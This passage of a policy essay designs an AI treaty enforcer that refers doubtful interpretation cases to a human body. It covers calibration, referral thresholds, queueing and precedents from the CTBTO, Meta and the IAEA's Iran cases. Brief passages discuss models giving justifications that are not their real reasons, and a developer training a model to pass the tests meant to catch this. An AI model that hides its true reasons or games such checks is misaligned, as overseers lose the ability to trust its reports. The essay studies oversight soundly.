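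The same study shows that models can all agree on a response that doesn't follow the text. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The refusal may have been wise, but under their specification no topic was off limits and they were supposed to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. If a treaty panel shared an assumption like that, its entropy would be zero and the enforcer would never refer the question.

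### Asking the model how sure it is

The enforcer could also ask each model for a probability directly. After considering the arguments on both sides, a model can answer "60%", which a single yes or no cannot express. Its answer can also reveal doubt when it reaches the same verdict on every run but rates the matter as close. But a stated 60% can't be trusted until someone compares such estimates with results. The probability that a model assigns internally to the word "yes" is no better. Purushothama and colleagues declined to treat it as confidence because it measures how likely the model is to produce that word.

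Some leading models often guess when they do not know. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, allows a model to decline to answer. The key figure is the share of the questions it fails to get right that it answers wrongly instead of declining. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting, down from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

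The test covers facts, not law. A model that invents a date may still recognise an ambiguous clause, so these rates do not predict how an enforcer would behave. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the test in October, it revised the ambiguous questions. That is sensible for a test of knowledge, but an enforcer needs to recognise such questions.

The rates are still relevant because two models from one developer differed so much, and guessing less did not make GPT-6 Astra less accurate. That suggests that a model's tendency to guess depends partly on how its developer trains it, so the parties could specify a limit on guessing and test for it. A low rate is not enough by itself, since a model could achieve it by declining almost everything. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gave the lowest rate, 1%, to a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B, and an enforcer like that would send almost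 every case to the interpretive body.

### From a vote share to a probability

Suppose the panel votes 14 to 6 that State A broke the cap. The enforcer needs to know how likely the interpretive body is to find a breach, and that probability can differ from the panel's 70% vote share because the interpreters share errors, lean towards broad readings, and read the text differently from people.

Several comparisons show how much a model's answers can differ from people's. Purushothama and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers to 138 insurance disputes with answers from more than 1,300 people. GPT-4 matched the human majority in at most 83% of the disputes, even with a cut-off chosen using the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched it in 61%. In one dispute, an artist filled a bathtub with paint, and the tub cracked and leaked through the floor. The policy covered a sudden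 flow of water "from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17% of the people did.

Patel and colleagues also found that their models tended to favor governments and companies more than the human participants did. The median person allowed 10 days of detention before an immigrant's removal, while the median model allowed 90. A similar bias could make a treaty enforcer too lenient, because its accused parties are governments.

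Judges also differ from models in how they decide cases. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment, varying how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the opposite was true of the judges. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report of a lecture Eric Posner gave in April 2026, describes a separate experiment on which jurisdiction's law should apply. There, the models followed the rules consistently and without mistakes, while the judges varied and sometimes erred. The models were arguably the better lawyers in both experiments, but they would have been poor predictors of what the judges did.

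Past rulings can correct for this. The procedure would be:

1. Collect questions that the interpretive body has answered.
2. Run the panel on each question, without the answer, and record the vote share.
3. Group the questions by vote share.
4. In each group, count how often the body found a breach.
5. Report that frequency for a new case instead of the raw vote share.

Suppose the body has answered 199 questions. In 40 of them, between 60% and 80% of the panel voted for a breach, and the body found a breach in 22 of those 40. State A's 14 to 6 vote falls in this group, so the enforcer should report a calibrated 55% chance that the body would find a breach. The entropy of the panel's vote was 0.88 bits, but the entropy at 55% is 0.99 bits, so State A's case is more doubtful than the vote suggested.

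With forty cases, the 95% confidence interval around 0.55 runs from about 0.40 to 0.69. Narrowing it to five points either way would take nearly 400 rulings in that group alone. Fitting a smooth curve through all 199 answers would use the data better than splitting them into groups, but the estimates would still be imprecise.

A new treaty would have no rulings. Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that a tribunal work through hypothetical cases in advance, which would help. The interpretive body could answer a large set of test questions before the enforcer starts work, and the answers would also serve as its first case law. Members might take less care over a hypothetical case than a real accusation, and would feel less pressure, so real rulings should gradually replace the test answers.

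Once the treaty is running, the body would rule mainly on referred cases, so the enforcer would get almost no feedback on the cases it considered clear. The random review of refusals described in Section 2 would provide some. Members of the body who see the panel's vote before they rule may defer to it, which would make the panel look better calibrated than it is, so they should rule before seeing the vote. The enforcer would need to be recalibrated whenever a developer updated a model or the body's membership changed substantially.

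The figures can also be well calibrated but not useful. If the body finds a breach in half of its cases, an enforcer that reports 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its figures do not distinguish one case from another. A better test is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the reported probability and the result, with 1 for a breach and 0 for none. Lower scores are better. An enforcer that always reports 50% scores 0.25, while one that reports either 90% or 10% and is right nine times in ten scores 0.09.

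### Listing the answers that remain possible

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that produces a list of plausible answers instead of a probability. The user chooses how often the list should contain the correct answer, say 90% of the time.

The enforcer would first score each of the 199 answered questions by the share of the panel that voted against the body's eventual answer. It would sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 180th, because 90% of (199 + 1) is 180. Suppose that score is 0.75. For a new case, the enforcer would keep every answer that no more than 75% of the panel voted against. In State A's case, 30% voted against "breach" and 70% against "no breach", so both answers stay and the enforcer refers the question. If the vote had been 18 to 2 for "breach", 90% would have voted against "no breach", so only "breach" would remain and the enforcer could decide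 the case itself.

This method suits questions with several possible readings, and it works however biased the panel is. If the panel is often wrong, the cut-off rises and the lists get longer. But the 90% is an average, so the list could be right 97% of the time in easy cases and 60% in hard ones. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the old ones. That assumption will fail sooner for a treaty than in most uses of the method, because states change their conduct in response to rulings. The two tools also serve different purposes. The list can show the enforcer that a case is open, but not how likely a breach is, which the enforcer needs to know to weigh the harm from each kind of mistake.

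### Objections to trusting the number

Some critics think language models are not fit to interpret law at all. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports on models that sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Their factual answers were right 72% of the time on average, but their legal reasoning was accurate less than 40% of the time. One examiner commented that an answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". When another model graded the answers, its marks differed substantially from those of the human examiners. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) similarly argues that fluent text hides a gap between what the models do and what legal interpretation requires.

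The exam results are for 2025 models and may already be out of date. Measuring doubt also takes less skill than settling it. A panel of mediocre lawyers can show that a clause is contestable, as long as someone more capable decides what it means. Weak reasoning does harm when the panel wrongly finds a clause clear.

A deeper objection is that hard cases have no agreed right answer against which to check a probability. Janeček and Sartor (2026), in *Legal interpretation and AI*, give the example of a sign that reads "No vehicles in the park". No fact settles whether it bans a child's bicycle. They mention authoritative precedents as one possible benchmark, which is what calibration to past rulings uses. Once the body has ruled, a prediction of its ruling can be checked, even if the question of whether there was a breach had no answer before.

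The drawback is that the enforcer predicts the law instead of reasoning about it, so it will assign a low probability to an excellent argument that no tribunal has yet accepted. This is tolerable when the probability only decides whether people will hear the case, but much less so when the enforcer goes on to impose a penalty. A party's right to request a referral matters most when a penalty is possible. Janeček and Sartor urge "extreme caution" about letting AI agents act on their own interpretations.

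The models' written reasons may not help a party to challenge the figure. Posner warned in his lecture that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations" behind an AI's decisions. A model may reach a verdict for one reason and then justify it with a different, respectable one. This weakens one attraction of the proposal in *Treaty-Following AI*, in which agents would write out their reasoning before they act.

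The enforcer can test an interpreter's stated reasons by changing the facts of the case. Suppose an interpreter writes that State A's runs count as one because the second model learned from the first one's outputs. The enforcer removes that fact and asks again. If the verdict is still "one run", the stated reason did not produce it. The enforcer can also change a fact that should not matter, such as which country trained the models, and should discard the interpreter's vote if the verdict changes. Posner and Saran similarly learned what influenced GPT-4o by varying the case rather than by reading its explanation. Such tests catch crude rationalisation but may miss subtler kinds, especially if a developer trains its model to pass them.

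Human judges rationalise too, and they leave some of their reasons out of their opinions. Models learn from what Posner calls the "official story" of law, the reasons that judges publish. A judge weighing legal risk may also consider how a ruling will look on appeal, whether the losing side will obey it, and how much damage a mistake would do. Members of a treaty council might hesitate to find a major power in breach during a crisis, whatever the clause says. The panel's votes would not reflect that hesitation. Calibration would account for it only on average, and only if the earlier rulings included similar crises.

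The enforcer should report 0.55 for State A as an estimate of the ruling alone, without adjusting it for these worries, and state separately how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If it lowered the figure because a wrong accusation would be harmful, the interpretive body could not tell whether the legal case was weak or the potential harm was high.

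## Setting the referral threshold

The referral threshold combines the enforcer's 55% estimate for State A with the harm that each kind of mistake would do. C. K. Chow worked out the standard rule decades ago for machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could reject a character it could not make out, at a penalty, instead of guessing, which statisticians call the reject option.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule for cases with two possible answers. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a rejection, the machine should answer only when it gives one of the answers a probability above 1 − c. With c at 0.2, it answers when that probability is above 80% and otherwise leaves the case to someone else.

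### When a referral costs less than a guess

That version treats both mistakes as equally bad, which would be wrong for a cap on training, since nobody can undo a finished run. The rule still holds with unequal costs if the enforcer works out the expected cost of each option and takes the cheapest. The numbers here are invented, but the parties would have to agree on some like them:

- Suspending a party that has kept to the treaty costs 100.
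- Clearing a party that has broken it costs 200.
- Referring the case costs 15, plus 2 for each day of waiting.

If p is the probability of a breach, the expected loss is 100 × (1 − p) from suspending and 200 × p from clearing. With a 10-day answer, the loss from referring is 35. The enforcer therefore suspends when p is 0.65 or more, clears when p is 0.175 or less, and refers everything in between. For State A, p is 0.55, so the expected loss is 45 from suspending, 110 from clearing and 35 from referring, and the enforcer refers the case to the interpretive body.

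If the body takes more than 15 days, referring State A's case costs more than 45 and the enforcer should suspend. Referral is most worthwhile when p is one in three, where suspending and clearing both cost about 67. Referring such a case costs that much if the body takes about 26 days, so no case is worth referring if it takes longer.

The peak is at one in three because a wrong clearance is twice as bad as a wrong suspension. Ranking by entropy would put State A's case, at 0.99 bits, ahead of a case with p at one in three, at 0.92 bits. Yet with a 10-day answer, referral reduces expected loss by 10 in State A's case and by 32 in the other. A body with few free slots should first take the cases where referral reduces expected loss most.

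The parties will argue about the costs because the costs determine the thresholds. If State A persuaded the others that a wrong suspension costs 300, the enforcer would need p to reach 0.88 before suspending. If State A's rivals succeeded in raising the cost of a wrong clearance to 400, the enforcer would clear a party only when p fell below 0.09. The parties would find it easier to agree on costs for each class of case before anyone knows which party will be accused.

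The charge for waiting can also vary. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that differs from case to case. A dispute over a refundable fine might carry a charge of 0.5 a day instead of 2. The charge for a three-month answer would then be about 60, and the most doubtful cases would still be worth referring.

The enforcer can apply the rule without exact probabilities, because it only has to know which side of a threshold the case falls on, and errors near a threshold do little harm. This answers the common objection that the rule needs exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. State A's 0.55 isn't exact, since 40 comparable rulings left a range from about 0.40 to 0.69. If the true figure is 0.40, referral beats the next best option by 25. If it is 0.69,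 the enforcer should have suspended, but referral is worse by only 4.

### When the people may be wrong

We have assumed so far that the interpretive body is always right. It is clear what a mistake about a question of fact would be. For a question of meaning, the body's ruling is the standard that p is meant to predict, so a mistake has to mean something else, such as a ruling by a hurried panel that the full body would have rejected after a longer hearing.

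Let e be the chance of such a mistake, whichever side is right. This adds e × (200p + 100(1 − p)) to the cost of referral, which is 155e for State A. With e at 5%, referring State A's case costs about 43, still slightly less than suspending. Above about 6.5%, suspending costs less. Across all cases, a 5% error rate narrows the range of p in which the enforcer refers from 0.175–0.65 to about 0.21–0.57. The true loss from mistakes is probably larger, because a wrong ruling also governs later cases.

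The treaty organisation could estimate e by occasionally giving the same question to two panels that don't confer. If each panel errs independently 5% of the time, they will disagree on about 9.5% of the questions.

Chow's rule also depends only on the machine's uncertainty. Suppose an enforcer is 60% sure that a blurred satellite image shows a cooling plant. Chow's rule may send the image to the inspectors, but they may see the same blur and be right only 55% of the time. A method called learning to defer trains the system on records of the machine's answers and people's answers, so that it learns to refer only the cases where people are likely to do better.

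Most of the early work assumed one model, one person and a fixed set of past decisions, as *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) recounts, citing Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020). Recent work relaxes those assumptions in ways that a treaty organisation would need:

- **Few past decisions.** *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that developers can train strong deferral systems while asking experts far fewer questions. An interpretive body that has answered only 199 questions could not support the usual methods.
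- **Experts who come and go.** *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested a system on pictures that people had labelled. The researchers divided the labels into three groups, treated each group as one expert, and added errors so that each expert was reliable on only some kinds of picture. A simple rival system answered when it was at least 50% confident and otherwise picked an expert at random. The new system chose substantially more accurate experts.
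- **Tired experts.** *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how people's performance changes as their workload builds up, and sets both an upper and a lower limit on the work they receive. A lower limit makes sense for a treaty body too, since members who hear two cases a year will lose practice.

These methods are better suited to routing factual questions to the inspectors most likely to answer them correctly than to deciding which questions of interpretation to refer. Learning to defer needs a correct answer that is independent of the expert, and a ruling on what "training run" means has no such answer to be checked against. A system that compared the enforcer with hurried panels might stop referring a clause because the panels appeared to add little, which would remove the consent that justified referral.

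### What a queue does to the threshold

The waiting time in the formula depends on how many other cases the body has. For a body that can settle 40 cases a year, one at a time, the simplest queue formula is W = 1/(40 − arrivals), where W is the average time in years from referral to answer and arrivals is the number of new cases per year. This queue formula assumes that cases arrive at random and vary a good deal in length.

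| Cases referred per year | Average time to an answer | Range of p worth referring |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 days | 0.18 to 0.65 |
| 12 | 13 days | 0.21 to 0.59 |
| 20 | 18 days | 0.26 to 0.49 |
| 26 | 26 days | none |
| 36 | 3 months | none |
| 39 | 1 year | none |

To answer within 10 days, as in State A's example, the body must therefore be idle about 90% of the time. If it receives 20 cases a year, half of what it can handle, State A's case already falls outside the range and the enforcer should suspend. An administrator who sees a tribunal working at half capacity will be tempted to cut its budget, but the spare capacity keeps its answers quick.

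Each referral also slows the others. At 20 cases a year, one more case waits 18 days and adds a total of about 18 days to the waits of other cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this problem for language models that pass questions to congested experts. If the enforcer took into account the delay each referral caused to everyone, the body would receive at most about 16 cases a year.

Suppose the enforcer assesses 10,000 events a year. Sixteen referrals would be 0.16% of them, and 40, enough to make the queue grow without limit, would be only 0.4%. If 1% of the events were doubtful enough to refer, each year 100 cases would arrive and the backlog would grow by 60, or 18 months of work. Very low rates do occur, as in Nilsson's study, where Swedish courts referred 60 questions out of about 1.5 million judgments.

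Suppose 36 cases are referred a year and each panel can settle 40. Adding a second panel that shares the same queue would cut the average time to an answer from three months to about 11 days. But the two panels may read the same clause differently, and the full body would then have to settle the conflict, which would reduce the time saved.

The parties could also cap the referral rate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a model by Pietraszek that keeps rejections below a set share of cases and minimises the cost of mistakes within that limit. A cap limits the queue, but in a busy year the enforcer would decide some cases itself that it would have referred in a quiet year. A threshold that moves with the queue has the same defect, and a government will not easily accept being suspended without a hearing in November when its rival got one in March.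 Keeping the threshold fixed and calling in reserve panels when the queue grows seems fairer, though more expensive.

Averages also hide sudden surges. Appeals Centre Europe, which hears disputes between users and social media platforms in the EU, received nine times as many eligible cases in March 2026 as in April 2025, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). A new treaty body could face a similar surge once governments learn that asking is worthwhile.

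### Analysts behind an automatic list

The closest working example in arms control is the International Data Centre in Vienna. It serves the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions but is not yet in force. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, runs stations around the world that record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air.

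Computers automatically turn these signals into lists of events one, four and six hours after the recording. CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* explains that analysts then review every event on the last list. They discard events that are not real, correct the locations of the others and search the data for events the computers missed. The result is the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Another automatic step then screens out events that are clearly natural, such as very deep earthquakes, and governments judge the remaining events.

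Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, count 1.27 million events on the automatic lists from June 1999 to May 2023 and 760,000 in the reviewed bulletins. From 2000 to the end of 2024, the bulletins recorded about 815,000 events, roughly 90 a day. Ali and Alamneh, in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, found that analysts had added about 17% of the events in the final bulletin by scanning, and that most of these had magnitudes below 4.

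If that 17% held throughout, only about half of the events on the automatic lists reached the bulletin. Analysts also keep a second list of 945,000 events with looser entry criteria, so not all the events left out of the bulletin were false alarms.

The events that analysts add matter most for an AI enforcer. A referral threshold sends people the cases that the system classifies as uncertain, so it can't catch an event that the computers never detected. Analysts find such events only because they also search the raw data. If an enforcer referred only uncertain cases, its secretariat would need to do a similar search.

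Reviewing everything takes a lot of staff time. The centre aims to publish its bulletin within 10 days, and the target will be two days if the treaty enters into force. Qorbani and colleagues report that the number of events has grown significantly while the number of analysts has grown only slightly. At least 20% of the workload exceeds what the staff can handle, and the centre often needs two outside helpers.

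The comparison is limited because the analysts decide questions of fact. They use shared physical standards to determine whether the ground shook and where, and they never have to interpret what the treaty means by a nuclear explosion. Their speed is therefore weak evidence of how quickly an interpretive body could work, but their work does show that a treaty organisation can have people check machine output every day for 25 years.

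### Meta's moderation and its Oversight Board

Meta handles far more cases, and many of them do depend on what a rule means. Its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) reports that Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary user content in the EU from January to June 2025, 19.3 million of them automatically. Automation handled over 99% of the spam removals but only 11% of those for violence and incitement, where context matters more. A treaty could likewise set a different threshold for each clause, so that the enforcer counts chips by itself but refers most questions about the purpose of a run.

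Users filed 2.25 million complaints about the removals, and Meta restored 786,034 items, some of them after complaints from earlier periods. The median time to decide a complaint was 0.9 hours for Facebook and Instagram combined. That is fast enough for almost any deadline, but it cannot leave much time for deliberation.

Complaints are also an incomplete measure of error. Across both platforms, Meta later restored 4.1% of what it had acted on automatically. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which draws on worldwide data, estimates that about one removal in ten was wrong. The two figures cover different places and kinds of action, but Meta notes that some mistakes never get reversed. Designers who judged an enforcer only by successful appeals would therefore overestimate its accuracy.

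The restoration rate for Facebook posts also varied by language, from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Users' readiness to complain may explain some of this variation. Still, if a treaty has several official languages, the threshold should be tested in each one.

Meta funds an independent Oversight Board to decide its hardest cases, and must follow the Board's decisions on individual posts. In 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals, up by a third in a year, and issued 65 decisions, or one for about every 8,600 appeals (Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026)). Meta referred only eight of the cases and users sent the rest, so the Board would have seen very few cases if it had relied on Meta to refer those it was unsure about.

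A body that decides so few cases has to choose cases that settle many others. One of the Board's opinions concerned the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr". Meta had been removing posts that used it for people on its list of dangerous individuals, and the word accounted for more removals than any other. After the Board's advice, Meta ended the blanket ban. The daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word then rose by 19.5%. That one opinion dealt with a class of disputes that thousands of separate appeals could not have settled, and a treaty body limited to a few dozen cases a year should look for similar questions.

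Meta is moving more content enforcement to AI. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), it promises that new models will take over only after they consistently beat the existing systems in tests, and that people will make the final decision on appeals against account bans. Users' complaints suggest that this promise needs checking. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple who lost accounts with nearly a million followers. Meta rejected their appeal within a week and allowed no further review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for human review of appeals.

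Meta replies that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff, and that older tools had banned the accounts in question. A handful of stories can't establish how common such mistakes are, but they illustrate why a treaty should require a record of who decided each referred case. The Oversight Board regards the design as unsettled, since its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks the public how such systems should route cases to human reviewers.

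### Reviewers who agree with the machine

Referral is worthwhile only if the body's members think for themselves. For State A, the enforcer leans towards suspension, which has an expected loss of 45. When the body simply adopts that leaning, this loss is added to the 35 for the referral. If the body does this in more than about 22% of its cases, the enforcer would do better to suspend at once. That would spare the parties the delay, and they would lose only the appearance of human judgment.

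There is good evidence that people over-rely on machines. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that human review turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises, and cites dermatologists whose accuracy fell when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

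Members of a treaty body may be less prone to over-reliance than people in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of over-reliance and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. Where experts did something close to their real work, the effect was much weaker or absent. Diplomats and judges deciding whether a major power broke a treaty would have a lot at stake, but they would also have little time, and the AI would usually have analysed the file more thoroughly than they had.

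Experts may also follow a machine at first and later stop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool, then gradually returned to their old habits. One early test of a treaty body would therefore be a poor guide to its later conduct.

The remedies take little effort. Members should rule before they see the panel's vote, and should give written reasons whether they agree or disagree with the enforcer. If agreeing takes only a signature but disagreeing requires an opinion, the experiment with 2,784 people suggests that members will tend to agree. The referral document can also reveal the enforcer's view, for instance by putting the favoured reading first or arguing it at greater length, so the arguments should be in random order and of equal length.

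Calibration is a check on the members as well as the enforcer. If a well-calibrated enforcer assigns its favoured answer a probability of 55% in each of 40 cases, an independent body should choose that answer in about 22 of them. If the body chooses it in 36, either the members are deferring to the enforcer or the enforcer's probabilities are too low. The treaty organisation can tell which by having a different model, without access to the enforcer's favoured answer, write the referral in a random half of the cases. If the agreement rate is lower in that half, the members have been deferring to the enforcer.

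## How the IAEA Board and the chemical weapons Council have handled referred cases

Unlike the analysts in Vienna who review seismic signals, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have to judge whether a government broke a treaty. In both, technical staff gather the facts and a council of governments decides whether they amount to a breach. This is the closest working model of a referral procedure in arms control, and both have used it in some very bitter disputes.

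### The nuclear route from inspector to Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the secretariat and must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred". It must also report the matter to all member states, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every country.

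The Board has 35 seats. Some go to the states most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide or in their region, and the agency's full membership elects the rest with regional balance in mind. Each Board member has one vote, and none has a veto. Decisions on matters other than the budget normally need only a simple majority of those present and voting.

The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* notes that the word "shall" governs each step of the process, which makes it close to automatic on paper. The Association also explains that in practice the IAEA Board is a political body that decides whether a failure reported by the staff counts as non-compliance, and that the Statute gives it no criteria for deciding.

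The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a model agreement usually called INFCIRC/153, sets out more detailed rules. States that have renounced nuclear weapons under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) sign agreements based on it, which open all their nuclear material to inspection. Under paragraph 19, the Board may report a state if the Board concludes that inspectors are "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of this material to weapons. Before acting, the Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

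The double negative lowers the burden of proof, because the Board can act when inspectors cannot rule out diversion. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, traces this to the negotiators, who doubted that the agency could ever prove diversion. He also argues that the Board may not treat a lack of knowledge as proof of guilt. The usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, so on his reading the evidence must make diversion more likely than not. He adds that the agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers.

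The literal wording of paragraph 19 and Carlson's standard can give different results. If inspectors cannot rule out a diversion but consider it only 20% likely, the wording lets the Board report the state, whereas Carlson's standard would require more evidence. A treaty that borrowed this clause for an AI enforcer should specify how likely a breach must be before it can be reported.

Paragraph 19 covers factual uncertainty, and the model agreement has separate steps for disputes about meaning. The agency and the state must consult if either asks. The state can have the Board consider any question of interpretation and can take part in the discussion. If negotiation fails, either side can take the dispute to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. Each side picks one arbitrator, and those two choose the third. If a seat stays empty for 30 days, the President of the International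 Court of Justice can fill it.

The tribunal cannot hear a dispute about a finding under paragraph 19, or about what the Board does as a result. Article 22 of the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974) contains the same exception. Independent arbitrators can therefore interpret the agreement in routine disputes, but not when the case could go to the Security Council. The negotiators presumably wanted to stop a suspected state from using litigation to delay the Board. The drawback is that the accused state has no neutral body to appeal to in the most serious cases.

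### Iran from 2003 to 2006

The Director General first reported to the Board in June 2003 that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities. For more than two years the Board criticised Iran without using the word "non-compliance", while France, Germany and the United Kingdom negotiated with Tehran. On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, but put off reporting it to the Security Council. On 4 February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to make that report.

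The referral came 32 months after the first staff report, but it had consequences. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that the Security Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and adopted a series of sanctions when Iran did not comply. Russia and China abstained on the finding in 2005 but voted for the report in 2006, and neither vetoed the sanctions.

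The agency went on investigating Iran's past work for almost another decade. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) describes a 2007 work plan that resolved most of the open questions, and a final assessment that the Director General sent to the Board in December 2015. The Board then closed the file, but a new one opened after inspectors found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared.

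### Why South Korea and Egypt escaped a finding

Carlson counts six states that the Board has reported for non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The list does not include South Korea or Egypt, although both had failed to declare nuclear material or activities. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%, and had separated a little plutonium in the 1980s. Early in 2005 the Director General reported undeclared experiments in Egypt. According to Carlson, the Board considered these breaches very serious but did not find either state in non-compliance.

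Carlson defends this as proportionate judgment. He takes non-compliance to mean a material breach, one that undermines the purpose of the agreement, rather than any failure to follow the rules. An undeclared activity creates a presumption that the state may be diverting material, which the state must then rebut. The Board considers the quantity and quality of the material and whether the work would fit a path to a weapon. South Korea and Egypt had poorly trained or poorly supervised safeguards authorities, which offered an innocent explanation, but Iran's hiding of an enrichment plant is much harder to explain that way.

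The political explanation is that both countries had allies on the Board. South Korea is an ally of the United States and Egypt a close partner, and few governments wanted either referred to the Security Council. Romania's case gives this explanation some support. In 1992 its new government told the agency that the communist regime it had replaced had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium. The quantity was no more alarming than South Korea's, but the Board reported the matter to the Security Council, for information only. The Romanian government wanted the report, so the Board could make it without political difficulty.

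Both explanations are probably partly right. The Iranian programme was far larger than the South Korean experiments, and even a Board without allegiances might well have treated the two cases differently. But the Board never adopted a written test that would let anyone check whether its decisions were consistent. Carlson finds it surprising that "non-compliance" still has no accepted definition, and recommends that the agency and its members agree on one.

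### The second referral of Iran

On 31 May 2025 the Director General sent the Board a staff report on the uranium particles, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). According to the Board's later summary, the report concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and related activities at three locations, and that the agency could not tell whether Iran had used up the material, mixed it with declared stock, or kept it outside inspection.

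Twelve days later, on 12 June, the Board adopted the resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025). It found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance and, separately, that the agency was "not able to verify" that there had been no diversion. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reported 19 votes in favour, 11 abstentions, and three votes against from China, Russia and Burkina Faso. The Board postponed the report to the Security Council to give diplomacy more time.

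Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Over the following year, the Board had four regular opportunities to send the report but did not send it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a resolution of 10 June, repeated that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance and again held the report back. Arms Control Today dates the non-compliance finding to June 2026, but the resolution dates it to 12 June 2025.

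On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

| Date | What the Board decided on Iran | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Found non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Found non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
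| 10 June 2026 | Repeated the finding, held back the report | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Iran responded to several of these votes by cooperating less. After the 2025 finding, it announced a new enrichment site and better centrifuges, according to DW. After a further resolution that November, it cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The Board delayed to leave room for a settlement, but the agency could see less of Iran's programme after the delay than before it. Before the attacks, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, notes that nobody outside Iran knows how much of it has survived.

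### Deadlock in the Security Council

The 2026 referral imposes no sanctions, as IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) points out, and any new Security Council measure faces a likely veto from Russia or China. Eight days after the Board's vote, both countries vetoed a US proposal to extend the mandate of an expert panel that monitors the UN sanctions on Iran that returned in 2025. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports 11 votes in favour and two abstentions. Russia told the meeting that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue and had no legal basis for discussing it.

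The UN General Assembly took up the veto on 1 October, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), but it cannot override one. The Security Council met on Iran again in late October. *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, describes Russia once more rejecting the legality of the meeting. So the IAEA Board reached a decision despite Russian and Chinese opposition, but the Security Council, which received that decision, could not.

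### Was a technical matter politicised?

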